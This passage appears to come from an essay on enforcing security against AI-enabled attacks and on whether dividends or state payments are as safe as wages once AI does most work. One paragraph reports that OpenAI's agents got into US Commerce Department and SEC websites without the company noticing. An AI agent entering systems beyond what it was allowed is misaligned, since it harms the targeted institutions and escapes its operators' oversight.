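Organisations can defend themselves even if nobody catches the attacker. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. So a government can demand better security from hospitals and banks, which have known addresses and could lose assets or licences if they don't comply. Governments can also reach the companies that sell computing power and access to models more easily than the people who misuse those services.

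Known owners can also escape enforcement if nobody notices a breach at the time. OpenAI is identifiable and has plenty to lose, but *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes how its agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the SEC, the financial regulator, in the middle of the year without the company noticing. Görgen also criticises the commitments that leading AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September, because they give no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors may spot more breaches, but punishing them still depends on ordinary courts and regulators.

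### Is a dividend as safe as a wage?

If AI does most of the work, people may have to live on investments or government payments. Kulveit argued that they would then depend more on the state, which enforces property rights and collects the taxes that fund the payments. Davidson replied that people already depend on the state completely, because a worker's wages and savings wouldn't be safe without courts and police either. He agreed that the state would matter more to people who lived on government payments, but expected many to own capital instead.

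Duvenaud's point about theft is the better reason for concern. If the government seized everything they owned, a worker with a salary of €40,000 a year and €50,000 in savings would lose 15 months' pay but could earn more. An investor who gets the same income from €1 million in shares would lose all future income. The state may be no more likely to fail than before, but its failure would do much more harm.

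Workers can also enforce their wages simply by stopping work if they aren't paid, so usually only about a month's wages are at risk. An investor whose dividend doesn't arrive has nothing to withhold and must rely on a court. Salib and Goldstein's argument for trade applies here too, because people are safest when the other side gains by continuing to deal with them, and someone who merely owns things offers no such gain.

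Davidson's side can reasonably reply that small investors would not be the only owners who want secure property rights. Rich people, companies and perhaps AIs that own property would want them too, and a government that took ordinary people's shares might frighten them all. However, states have often protected some owners while taking from others, and a law that confiscated only small holdings could leave the largest owners richer.

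Retired people already live on savings and transfers, and in wealthy democracies they mostly get what they were promised. This partly supports Davidson, but pensioners also vote in large numbers, and their governments still need their children's work. Nobody has seen how well a state honours such promises when it needs hardly anyone's work.

The form of the income also matters. A monthly payment from a single government could end with one budget vote, but a person who owned shares in several countries could lose them all only if several governments failed at about the same time.
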